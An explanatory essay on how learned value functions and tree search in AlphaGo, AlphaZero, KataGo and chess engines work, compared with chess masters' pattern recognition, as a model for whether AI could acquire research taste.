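# Learned value functions in game-playing AI as a model for research intuition

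## What a value function is and why research taste is compared to one

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, a value function assigns each situation a number that estimates how well things will go from then on. The idea became widely known through DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi. Both programs used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from a board position without playing the game out. Strong human players can do this too, and good scientists seem to have a similar ability to judge which ideas to drop and which to pursue well before anyone can show they were right. Some AI researchers believe a machine could acquire this scientific judgment much as AlphaGo learned to evaluate board positions. Others doubt this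 because they suspect board games are unusually well suited to this kind of learning.

### States, policies and values

A state is the situation in which a decision has to happen; in Go, roughly, the stones on the board and whose turn it is. An action is one of the choices open in that state, such as placing a stone. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so a beginner and a master at the same board follow different policies. The return is the total reward from a state until the end of the episode. Go pays nothing until the game is over, so the return is simply 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The value function is then

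V(s) = E[return | start in s, follow the policy from there],

where E stands for the average over all the ways the game might go.

Suppose a program simulates ten continuations, usually called rollouts, from a position and wins six of them. It then estimates the position's value as 0.6. With only ten games, the standard error is about 0.15, so the position might well be even. A thousand games would reduce the error to about 0.015.

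A position's value depends on the policy of the player who continues from it. If one of twenty legal moves wins and the other nineteen lose, the position has a value of 0.05 for a player who moves at random and 1 for a player who always finds the winning move. Anyone who wants a value function for research therefore has to specify who will be doing the research.

Rollouts, which play a game to its end to see who wins, take a lot of compute. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Patel interviewed Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who spent a sabbatical in 2026 rebuilding the program. Jang estimates that Go has roughly 361 possible moves per turn and up to 300 turns, so a full tree of continuations would be far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. Monte Carlo tree search grows only part of the tree and runs more simulations on the branches that look best, but without further help it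 still has to play each branch to the end. Human players stop dozens of moves earlier because they can see who is winning. Jang's explanation is that they have in effect already run a huge number of playouts through experience, and can now judge the average result at a glance.

A value network is a neural network that learns to estimate the probability of winning from a board position. Its output is near 0.5 in the opening, where similar positions have led to both wins and losses, and moves towards 0 or 1 as the outcome becomes clearer.

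The shortcut helps with learning as well as with playing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, explained why to Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, in November 2025. In the plain form of reinforcement learning, a language model may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a problem before it gets a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A value function can indicate a problem sooner. A chess player who blunders a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Likewise, a program that concludes after a thousand steps that its approach to a mathematics problem is hopeless can immediately correct the decision that led it to that approach.

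Sutskever said that anything done with a value function can also be done without one, only more slowly. The slower way takes some extra computer time in Go, but in research it can take a laboratory a year, so speed may be most of what a researcher wants.

### Research taste, and how much of it machines have

Research taste is judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it in language models, divides it into strategic taste (noticing that an anomaly deserves attention and choosing a problem) and tactical taste (designing an experiment that tells two hypotheses apart and interpreting the results).

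In his Go project, for example, Jang tested an idea for relabelling stored positions with fresh search results. After a few experiments, he had to decide whether to run another, and he chose to give up and move to a different track. In value-function terms, the state was everything he had learned so far plus the time and money he had left, and he judged that carrying on was worth less than starting elsewhere. Running all the remaining experiments might have settled the matter, but it would have used up more of that time and money.

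Jang did much of this work through Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Anthropic's models from the first half of 2026. When Patel asked what they were good at, Jang said tuning, which they did in a more open-ended way than the old practice of trying out a grid of settings. A model might notice that the gradients in one layer were too small and rewrite the code to fix it. The models could also run a whole experiment from a description of the plot he wanted, then write a report with a guess at the causes. But they were poor at choosing the next experiment, and they did not reconsider an approach that had stopped making sense. Jang often had to suspect an infrastructure bug himself, though Claude would find the answer once he asked the right question.

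This is one man's experience on one project, and Jang said that the result might differ with stronger models. Stronger models now exist, but most do badly on the closest thing to a direct test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, human experts scored an estimated 77%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60%, and every other frontier model they tried, including the newer Opus 5, was within noise of chance. Fable 5 did improve when it thought longer (48% at low effort, 60% at maximum), as one would hope if slow deliberation can produce this sort of judgment. But it was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time.

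Ten researchers rated 135 proposals and, before discussing them, agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The human figure reached 77% only after they had talked through their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept just the comparisons in which a strongly confident rater put the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The score therefore measures agreement with confident experts. It doesn't measure which proposals would have led to better research, which is what a value function would have to predict.

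The laboratories, meanwhile, have not handed over the choice of direction. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities.

### The argument from Go

If current models lack taste, the proposal is to give it to them the way AlphaGo got its judgment. Search is slow but accurate, and with enough simulations it finds better moves than the network would have picked unaided. Training the network to imitate those moves teaches it to find them without searching. The search then runs again, starting from the improved network. By Jang's account, AlphaGo needed a large bank of specialised chips and tens of thousands of simulations per move against Lee Sedol, whereas a later network can do much of that work in a single pass.

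In research, the slow way to find out whether a direction is good is to pursue it, which might take a laboratory six months. With records of enough projects, a network might learn to predict a project's outcome from its early state. The laboratory could use these predictions to choose better projects, and the results would further train the network.

The weak step is the claim that the slow procedure is accurate. In Go, a computer can play any branch to the end and count the score. An experiment's result doesn't settle whether a research direction is good, because a run can fail when the idea is wrong or when the code has a bug. Patel recalled Sutskever saying that a strong prior belief in an idea lets him tell these apart and persevere. If that's right, researchers need some taste to interpret the evidence that is supposed to teach it.

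The most literal version of the comparison is in a personal blog post by mohammed840. *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research* treats hypotheses as the nodes of a tree and experimental runs as its branches, with a value function made of benchmark scores, "experiment taste" and judgment. Taste is therefore already part of the value function that was meant to supply it.

Jang's more practical version is to train automated researchers on Go itself. He would ask them to predict, for example, how much a change to the training method will raise a program's win rate, then check the prediction by having the program play games. The skill might later carry over to robotics or biology. His evidence is that people at DeepMind moved from games to language models and presumably learned something useful from the earlier work. Patel pointed out that observers used to blame Google's slow start in language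 models on its attachment to the older approach, and Jang conceded that the question is still unsettled.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the broadest case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They want science agents to learn from the results of their experiments, such as the measured strength of a new material, and they expect value functions to return in a form that can handle long, unfinished streams of experience. They object to rewards based on a human expert's opinion of an experiment before it is run, because an agent that learns from such ratings cannot discover ideas that the rater underrates. A model trained on preferences like those in *TASTE* would have the same limit. Silver and Sutton concede, however, that game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with one precise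 reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They base their belief that agents can now do this on newer systems that act on computers and reason in language, and on mathematics more than on laboratory science.

Some sciences already use learned estimates like those in game-playing AI. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, moves directly from AlphaGo to what he calls machine intuition at Google DeepMind, where he has led the science programme. One example is GNoME, a system for finding new materials. The laws of quantum chemistry are well understood but take a lot of computation to simulate, so his colleagues trained a network to approximate them, replacing a long calculation with a quick estimate, much as in Go. The network proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Chemists still have to make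 and test the promising candidates. People also chose the problem GNoME worked on, and choosing problems is part of research taste. Kohli adds that scientists who work with more open-ended AI agents must now specify a problem very precisely, or the agents return solutions that violate unstated assumptions.

### The doubts

Patel's hardest question was about how to choose a problem. He asked the listener to imagine it was 2015, before anyone had published the scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing power. What automatic procedure would have picked out the scaling-laws paper from all the other papers with plots? Jang had none to offer, and he gave a harder example himself. Deep learning took decades of faith, with a committee at every step saying that it was a bad idea. A value function trained on the outcomes visible along the way would presumably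 have given it a low score too.

A more technical doubt is whether a network can learn such values at all. Patel raised this with Sutskever, citing the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. His concern was that the possible paths through a long problem are so varied, and include so many wrong turns that the solver later reverses, that it may be hard to assign a value to a half-finished attempt. Sutskever called this a lack of faith in deep learning. His reply expresses confidence more than it offers an argument, although people who bet against deep learning because a problem seemed too hard have often been wrong.

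In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher of science Khosrowi (2026) raises four concerns about machine-learning systems that predict future discoveries and suggest questions to researchers, and so take over part of setting science's agenda.

### The four features

Much of the disagreement comes down to four features that Go has and research may lack. Each supplies something different to learning.

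- Fixed rules let a program work out exactly where any move leads, so it can look ahead without touching the world, and last month's lessons stay true.
- Cheap simulation supplies quantity. Jang reckons that a strong Go program, once the work of a whole DeepMind team with millions of dollars, now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing.
- Unambiguous terminal outcomes, the results that settle how an episode went, supply labels that nobody needs to argue over. Human players finish a game by agreeing on who owns what; Go programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a computer can simply count.
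- A self-play opponent, meaning a copy or earlier version of the program itself, supplies opposition of the right strength at every stage.

An equally strong opponent keeps a program's results informative. Patel noted that the information in a pass-or-fail result depends on the chance p of passing, by the formula H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The result carries one bit at even odds, but only about 0.0002 bits at one success in 100,000. A program that plays its own copy stays close to even odds however strong it becomes, while a program that works on a hard open problem may start with a chance of success so low that it never sees a success to learn from.

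A system can sometimes learn without everything a game provides. Protein folding had no opponent, but in Kohli's account it had a measurable goal and decades of experimental structures to train on. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more, because a proof checker provides the rules and determines whether each proof is valid. Drug development is much harder to learn this way because, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge, a new drug still needs real-world trials, which cannot be completed quickly.

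## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero turned search into quick judgment

Go has all four features, yet for decades nobody could write a program that judged a Go position well. Chess programs stopped their search early and scored the position with a formula that experts had tuned by hand. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) write in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that researchers had thought Go too complex for this approach. The best Go programs instead relied on rollouts and played at the level of strong amateurs.

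AlphaGo combined a value network with a policy network. The policy network picked out a few plausible moves in each position, so the search could mostly ignore the rest of the 250 or so legal ones.

### Training AlphaGo

The team first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using about 29 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on the KGS Go server. On test positions, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. The team also trained a much cruder policy for rollouts. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time but picked a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full network.

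Matching human moves is a different goal from winning, so the team then made a copy of the network and let it improve by self-play. In one day the copy played 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, a variety that kept it from specialising against its latest version. Training raised the probability of every move the copy had made in games it won and lowered the probability of every move in games it lost. The trained copy won more than 80% of games against the original network. Without running any simulations, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

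Last, the team trained a value network to predict who would win from a given position if the self-play policy played both sides.

### The value network that memorised its games

The team tried training the value network on the same set of human games, with each position labelled by who went on to win. This failed because the network overfit. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions.

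The problem was that the 29 million positions in this data came with only 160,000 independent results, one per game. Each game contributed about 180 positions, all with the same label, and successive positions differed by a single stone. A network can do very well on such data by recognising which game a position comes from and recalling who won, but this is useless on a new game.

So the team generated 30 million new games. In each, the human-imitating policy played until just before a randomly chosen move number. The program then made one random legal move, for variety, and the stronger self-play policy finished the game. Only the position right after the random move went into the training set, together with the game's final result. After training on these positions, the network had an error of 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set. The training error went up because the network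 could no longer rely on memorizing game results.

Producing thirty million labels took thirty million complete games, which was feasible only because a network can play Go very quickly. A laboratory's records are much more like the human games, because daily logs from 500 projects contain only 500 results, however many days they cover.

Overfitting can also be reduced without generating new games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a single network on the human games to predict both the moves and the results. They gave the error on results only a hundredth of its usual weight. That error was 0.177 in training and 0.185 in testing. The network also had a newer, deeper design, which may account for some of the improvement. And the training still used 160,000 finished games,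 far more than the number of projects any laboratory has finished.

Once the overfitting was fixed, the value network could replace a lot of simulation. A single evaluation was nearly as accurate as rollouts with the strong self-play policy and used 15,000 times less computation.

### How the search works

AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, using both its policy network and its value network. For every move in the tree, it stored three numbers: the prior P, which is the probability the policy network gave the move; the visit count n; and the mean value Q of the positions the search had reached through that move. Each simulation had four steps.

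1. Selection. Starting from the current board, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds the new position to the tree and gets priors for the moves there from the policy network.
3. Evaluation. The value network estimates who is winning. AlphaGo also played a quick rollout to the end and averaged the two answers.
4. Backup. The program goes back up the path, adding one to each visit count and including the new estimate in each mean. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the estimate flips at every turn.

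After thousands of simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest mean value, because a move with few visits can have a high mean by luck.

The score in the first step is

Q + c P √N / (1 + n),

where N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network likes or that the search has rarely tried. Suppose a position has three moves, the search has made 24 visits so far, c is 1.5, and values are chances of winning.

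| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Mean value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.276 | 0.776 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.245 | 0.795 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.367 | 1.067 |

The next simulation goes to C, the move the policy network had rated lowest, because its one visit went well and one visit isn't much evidence. If the new evaluation is 0.20, C's mean falls to 0.45 and its score to 0.70, so the next simulation goes to B. If the evaluation is 0.70 again, C's score is 0.95 and it gets another visit. The prior determines which moves the search tries first, but its influence shrinks as visits accumulate.

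AlphaGo played better when its move priors came from the policy trained to imitate humans than when they came from the self-play policy, even though the imitation policy lost most of its games against the self-play policy. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans consider a range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, was better when trained on the stronger self-play policy's games. If research works similarly, the person with the best list of ideas to try may not be the person who best judges how they are going.

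The team also used Elo ratings to measure how much each part contributed. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games.

| What AlphaGo used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts, with a simpler policy | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

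In 2016, then, learned judgment hadn't yet overtaken simulation. With only the value network to evaluate positions, AlphaGo was about 240 points weaker than with only rollouts, though still stronger than every other Go program. The two together were much better than either, presumably because they made different mistakes: the value network approximated strong play, and the rollouts gave an exact score for weak play. The full program, running on many machines, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. (In five faster, informal games he won two.)

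### Expert iteration

AlphaGo's search found better moves than its policy network did, but the version that beat Fan Hui didn't use those moves in training. For the match against Lee Sedol, the team had the full program, including search, play fast games against itself, then retrained the value network on those games, and repeated this several times. The policy network still learned nothing from the search.

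Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) set out the full loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. They compare it to how people learn a game, with intuition suggesting which lines to analyse and repeated analysis slowly improving the intuition. In expert iteration, a neural network called the apprentice corresponds to intuition, and a tree search called the expert corresponds to analysis.

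1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program samples positions from them.
2. The expert searches each sampled position and records which moves it prefers.
3. The program trains a new apprentice to reproduce those preferences.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's search in the next round.

Two things limit progress in each round: how much better the search is than the network that guides it, and how closely the next network can copy the search.

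Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. They used a 9×9 board and 10,000 simulations per move. Their first question was what exactly the apprentice should copy. It could learn just the move the search chose. Or it could learn the share of visits each move received, n(s,a)/n(s), with the loss

L = −Σ [n(s,a)/n(s)] log π(a|s),

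where the sum runs over the moves a in position s, and π(a|s) is the apprentice's probability for each one. If the search gives 5,100 visits to one move and 4,900 to another, the first method treats the second move as simply wrong. The visit shares treat the two as nearly equal, which is what the search found. The apprentice then has more reason to get the positions right where the choice matters.

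After training on 100,000 searched positions, the two kinds of apprentice predicted the search's chosen move about equally well (error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%), but the one trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. Anthony and colleagues then added three more batches of 100,000 positions. The resulting network, which picked its moves without search, won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from. This result directly demonstrates search turning into quick judgment, though on a small board and with a fairly weak search that used random rollouts.

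The researchers then put this network inside the search. The guided search won 97% of games against plain search with the same number of simulations. It ran at half the speed, so plain search could run twice as many simulations in the same time. But plain search with twice the simulations won only 56% of games against plain search with the original number, so nearly all of the gain came from the network's guidance.

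The value network was harder to train. Anthony and colleagues say that avoiding severe overfitting takes more than 100,000 independent samples, and playing that many games at 10,000 simulations per move would have taken too much computation. They let the apprentice finish the games instead, which takes very little computation. The network therefore learned how positions turn out for a player who doesn't search, which is somewhat different from what they wanted. Even so, when they added it after collecting about 550,000 positions, the system clearly outperformed one that continued without it for the same length of time.

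"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" also compared expert iteration with the self-play method from AlphaGo's second stage, starting both from the same network. Expert iteration learned faster and reached stronger play, and its five training runs hardly differed. The final program beat MoHex 1.0 in 75.3% of games when both used the same number of simulations. MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Olympiad since 2009, but a version newer than 1.0 existed and wasn't available for a match.

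### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind had developed the same loop independently. AlphaGo Zero ran it on Go with, by the estimate of Anthony and colleagues, about 100,000 times as much training computation. It started from random play, used no human games and dropped the rollouts. One network produced both the move probabilities p and the value v, and training minimised a single loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

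The first term compares the predicted value with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player wins, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with the search's visit shares π. The third penalizes large network weights θ to reduce overfitting. Its constant c is different from the c in the selection formula.

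The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat that version 100–0 in a match. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games.

For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network from the first run (54.3% against 49.0%), yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Here, closer agreement with experts did not mean better judgment, which is another reason for caution about the *TASTE* scores.

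The second run also gives the best measure of how much of the search ended up in the network. Silver and colleagues entered the network in a tournament without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, and it earned an Elo rating of 3,055. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched with 176 graphics processors, was rated 3,144. The Elo formula therefore gives the network nearly four wins in ten against it, which is remarkable for play without search. But the version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and against that version the formula gives the network only about one win in fifty. Jang remarks that a later network can do much of that program's work in one pass, but that would be too generous a description of this network.

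AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. If Elo ratings were exact, a gap of 2,130 points would mean that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the version with search. Nobody played that match, and Elo ratings are rough across such large gaps. Still, after training on 29 million games to imitate its search, the network alone remained far weaker than the search. Both had improved enormously, because the search used the network's quick judgments and the network learned from the search's results.

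AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same loss, with z = 0 for a draw, and ran 800 simulations per move. They trained a separate network for each game.

| Game | Training games | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
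| Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

The times are short because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games in parallel. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero 80,000.

Silver and colleagues suggest that neural networks did poorly in earlier chess programs because of the search method they were paired with. A conventional chess search assumes that both sides pick the best-looking line, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages over all the positions in a branch, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. A value network for research would make many errors, so it would benefit from a search that tolerates them. But averaging doesn't help when the network makes the same mistake about every position in a branch.

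### Why every move gets a better label

In AlphaGo's self-play stage, each game produced one piece of feedback. If a player made 74 good moves and one blunder, and lost, all 75 moves were marked down. Good moves were eventually favored because they appeared in more wins than losses, but it took many games to average out the noise.

Search gives separate feedback on each move. In the worked example, suppose C keeps doing well until it has 900 of 1,600 visits. Its target is then 0.56, up from the probability of 0.1 that the network gave it. This correction doesn't depend on who wins the game. Because the search compares moves from the same position, the loser's positions get targets too, and so do positions that are already lost. Even a program far too weak to beat a decent player therefore gets useful feedback on every turn.

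Silver and colleagues claim that AlphaGo's search usually picks much stronger moves than the network alone. Patel went further in his introduction to the Jang interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, writing that the search suggests a strictly better action at every move. But a search guided by wrong values can recommend a worse move, which the network will then learn. To guard against this, AlphaGo Zero had each new network play 400 games against the best one so far, and the new network replaced it only if it won more than 55%. AlphaZero dropped this test and still learned well.

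The loop can start from a random network because some simulations near the end of a game reach a finished board, where the rules give the score without the network. The value network can learn those late positions first. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then rely on its estimates, and so on back towards the opening. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues began with a search that used no network and played random games to the end. In both cases, the first real information comes from the scoring rule.

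### What the loop takes from the game

AlphaGo Zero began without human knowledge of strategy, but it had perfect knowledge of the rules. With them, the search could return to the same position thousands of times and try something different. That is what makes the comparison between moves fair. A researcher who has spent the budget on one experiment can't go back and spend it on another. (DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of what moves do.)

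If a game lasts about 150 moves, the three-day run involved more than a trillion simulations. At 0.4 seconds per move, playing the games one at a time would have taken around nine years, but DeepMind ran them on parallel machines.

The unambiguous outcome is z, the only part of the training data that comes from outside the program's own estimates. Getting it right took some care even in Go. In training, the team scored games by the Tromp-Taylor rules and cut off any game that reached 722 moves. They also let the program resign hopeless games to save computation, so its own value estimate decided some of the results it learned from. To check these resignations, they disabled resignation in 10% of games and played those to the end. They set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would have given up a winnable game. A laboratory that used a value network to decide which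 projects to drop would need a similar check, which would mean paying to finish some projects it expected to fail.

In self-play, AlphaGo's policy faced randomly selected past versions of itself, AlphaGo Zero faced its best version so far, and AlphaZero faced its latest. In each case the opponent improved along with the learner, which kept the game's outcome, z, informative. The search also provided some opposition. Anthony and colleagues credit it with keeping their Hex player from learning plans that worked only against its current opponent, because the search considers several replies to each move it recommends.

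### Getting more from each finished game

Even in Go, the training loop gives the value function little to learn from. Search produces a new policy target for every position searched, but each game produces only one win or loss as a value target. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, designed the program KataGo largely to address this shortage. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after the equivalent of about 1.4 years of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about 74 years for ELF.

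Wu saw that value training benefits from many quick games, since each one adds a result, while policy training benefits from deep searches, since a shallow search hardly improves on the network's first choice. AlphaZero used the same number of simulations on every move, a compromise that suited neither. KataGo ran a full search, at first 600 simulations, on a random quarter of its moves and a fast search, at first 100, on the others. It trained only on the positions with a full search. In Wu's tests, training without this method took 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength.

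The largest single speedup in KataGo's training came from having the network predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, as well as the winner. Without these extra targets, training took 1.65 times as long. Wu's explanation is that the result alone doesn't show where a player went wrong. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, a network trained only on results needs many games to learn the cause, while one that also predicts ownership gets a large error in that corner.

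Wu's improvements multiply to a combined factor of about 9, while the comparison with ELF gives about 50. He thinks his short tests understate some of the gains, and he attributes part of the remaining gap to differences in engineering. It is also uncertain how well the methods transfer to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest precedent but notes that chess may need a different balance between finishing more games and searching more positions. Further strength in Go also took much more training. Wu's original run used 513 GPU-days, but KataGo's networks had been trained for more than 15,000 by the time of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which describes how to defeat KataGo.

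The extra targets are probably the most useful idea here for research, where there are few finished projects to learn from. Wu expects them to help whenever the outcome is a sum or a logical combination of smaller events, or correlates closely with them. Go meets this condition because the final score is a count of who owns each point. Research projects also have intermediate results, but someone would have to show that these correlate with a project's success before training on them.

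## Chess masters and value networks compared

AlphaGo Zero's network could judge a position without search, but the program was far stronger with search. Psychologists have likewise long argued about how much of a chess master's strength comes from seeing good moves at a glance and how much comes from calculating ahead. Their evidence is relevant to research taste because chess ratings make expert skill unusually easy to measure.

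### What a master sees

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players choose their moves. He found no large difference between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. But weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad moves, while masters went straight to good ones. After looking at a position for five seconds, masters could also put about 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back correctly from memory. Players below master level did much worse.

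Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player viewed a position for five seconds, then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, and others had the pieces on random squares.

| Positions | Master | Amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle games (24–26 pieces) | about 16 right | about 8 | about 4 |
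| Real endgames (12–15 pieces) | about 8 right | about 7 | about 4 |
| Nine puzzle positions | 81% right | 49% | 33% |

On the random boards, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real ones, and the master had no advantage. His general memory was therefore ordinary. He did better on real positions because they contain familiar arrangements of pieces.

A chess master recognised four of the nine puzzle positions, each within a second, but recalled them hardly better than the others (83% against 79%). So, unlike AlphaGo's first value network, he wasn't relying on memories of particular games.

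Chase and Simon also timed each piece as the players put it down. The players placed pieces in quick bursts, and the researchers treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new group, or chunk. The experiment had only one master, and over three-quarters of his chunks were of three familiar types: chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour. His first chunk in a middle game averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.4 for the beginner. But he also recalled more chunks (7.7 against 5.3), which was unexpected because, under the theory, everyone has about the same number of places in short-term memory.

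Simon and Gilmartin estimated from a computer simulation that mastery takes between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, and 50,000 became the usual figure. According to chunking theory, learning one chunk takes about eight seconds, so learning 50,000 would take only about 111 hours. Masters practise for far longer, presumably because they also have to learn what each pattern means for their next move.

Gobet and Simon revised the theory in 1996 to deal with some of its failures, and they describe the revision in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998). The original experiment had underestimated the size of chunks, partly because players could pick up only a handful of pieces at a time. When players used a computer instead of a physical board, the largest chunks of masters and grandmasters averaged up to 17 pieces. In the revised theory, a chunk that recurs often develops into a template,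 a larger pattern with slots for the details that vary. A template for a common opening might fix the pawns and leave a slot for a knight's position. Players can fill in the slots quickly, which explains how masters store so much in five seconds.

Experts also have a small advantage on random boards. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a review by Sala and Gobet of 45 studies with 1,401 participants, in chess and other fields. Experts probably have this advantage because a random arrangement still contains a few familiar fragments by chance.

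### Whether masters also search better

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the pattern theory left out most of what players do. A familiar pattern may suggest a first move, but the player still has to work out what follows from that move. In his rival theory, SEEK (search, evaluation, knowledge), skill comes from better search and better evaluation of the positions it reaches, both guided by general knowledge.

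Holding's best evidence came from a 1982 experiment with Reynolds. Players ranging from novices to experts saw random positions, and the stronger players were no better at remembering them but were better at finding the best move. Gobet and Simon reply that familiar patterns can appear as soon as a player imagines a few moves, so memory for the starting position is the wrong test. Their reply is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to refute.

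They accept that stronger players search slightly deeper on average but don't consider more alternatives. They also point out that SEEK doesn't explain how a player decides what to search.

Blitz chess, with five minutes for a whole game, leaves little time to calculate. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* makes two predictions. If fast recognition explains much of the difference in skill between players, their blitz results should closely follow their overall ratings. But less time should also narrow the gaps between them, because the better player can no longer use better search.

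An earlier paper by Gobet and Simon, *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, reports on Garry Kasparov's games against about half a dozen grandmasters at once, when he had little time to think about each move. His rating in these games was about 100 points lower than in tournaments, a drop that would have taken him from first in the world to around tenth. By the Elo formula, he would score 36% at this level against himself at tournament strength. He thus kept most of his strength with little time to think, but played significantly better with more.

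Chabris and Hearst later used grandmasters' errors in rapid and blindfold games to argue that search plays a larger role. Gobet defended pattern recognition in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, arguing that their data fit a theory in which patterns guide a selective search.

The evidence favours that combined view, which is close to how AlphaGo works. Chunks suggest moves worth analysing, as the policy network does. Masters also seem to have something like a value network, since de Groot found that they evaluate positions very quickly. But familiarity can mislead them. Given a choice of winning lines, players tend to pick a long standard one over a shorter unusual one.

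### A chess network that plays without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much a network can learn from a chess engine's search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran the engine Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

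They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters. It scored each legal move once and played the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

The network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move (95.6%). Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

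Against other programs on Lichess, however, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. In their own tournament, the network finished 412 Elo points below the Stockfish engine that had supplied its training data, which means it would be expected to score about one point in twelve games against that engine. Search therefore still mattered, and they could not tell whether a larger network would match Stockfish.

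The network had a weakness in winning positions. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so it rated mate in three no higher than mate in five. With no memory of its previous moves, it could switch from one winning plan to another until it drew or even lost. To fix this, the team let Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, so search contributed slightly to the 2895 rating. A laboratory that followed only its estimates of eventual success might similarly move between promising projects without finishing any.

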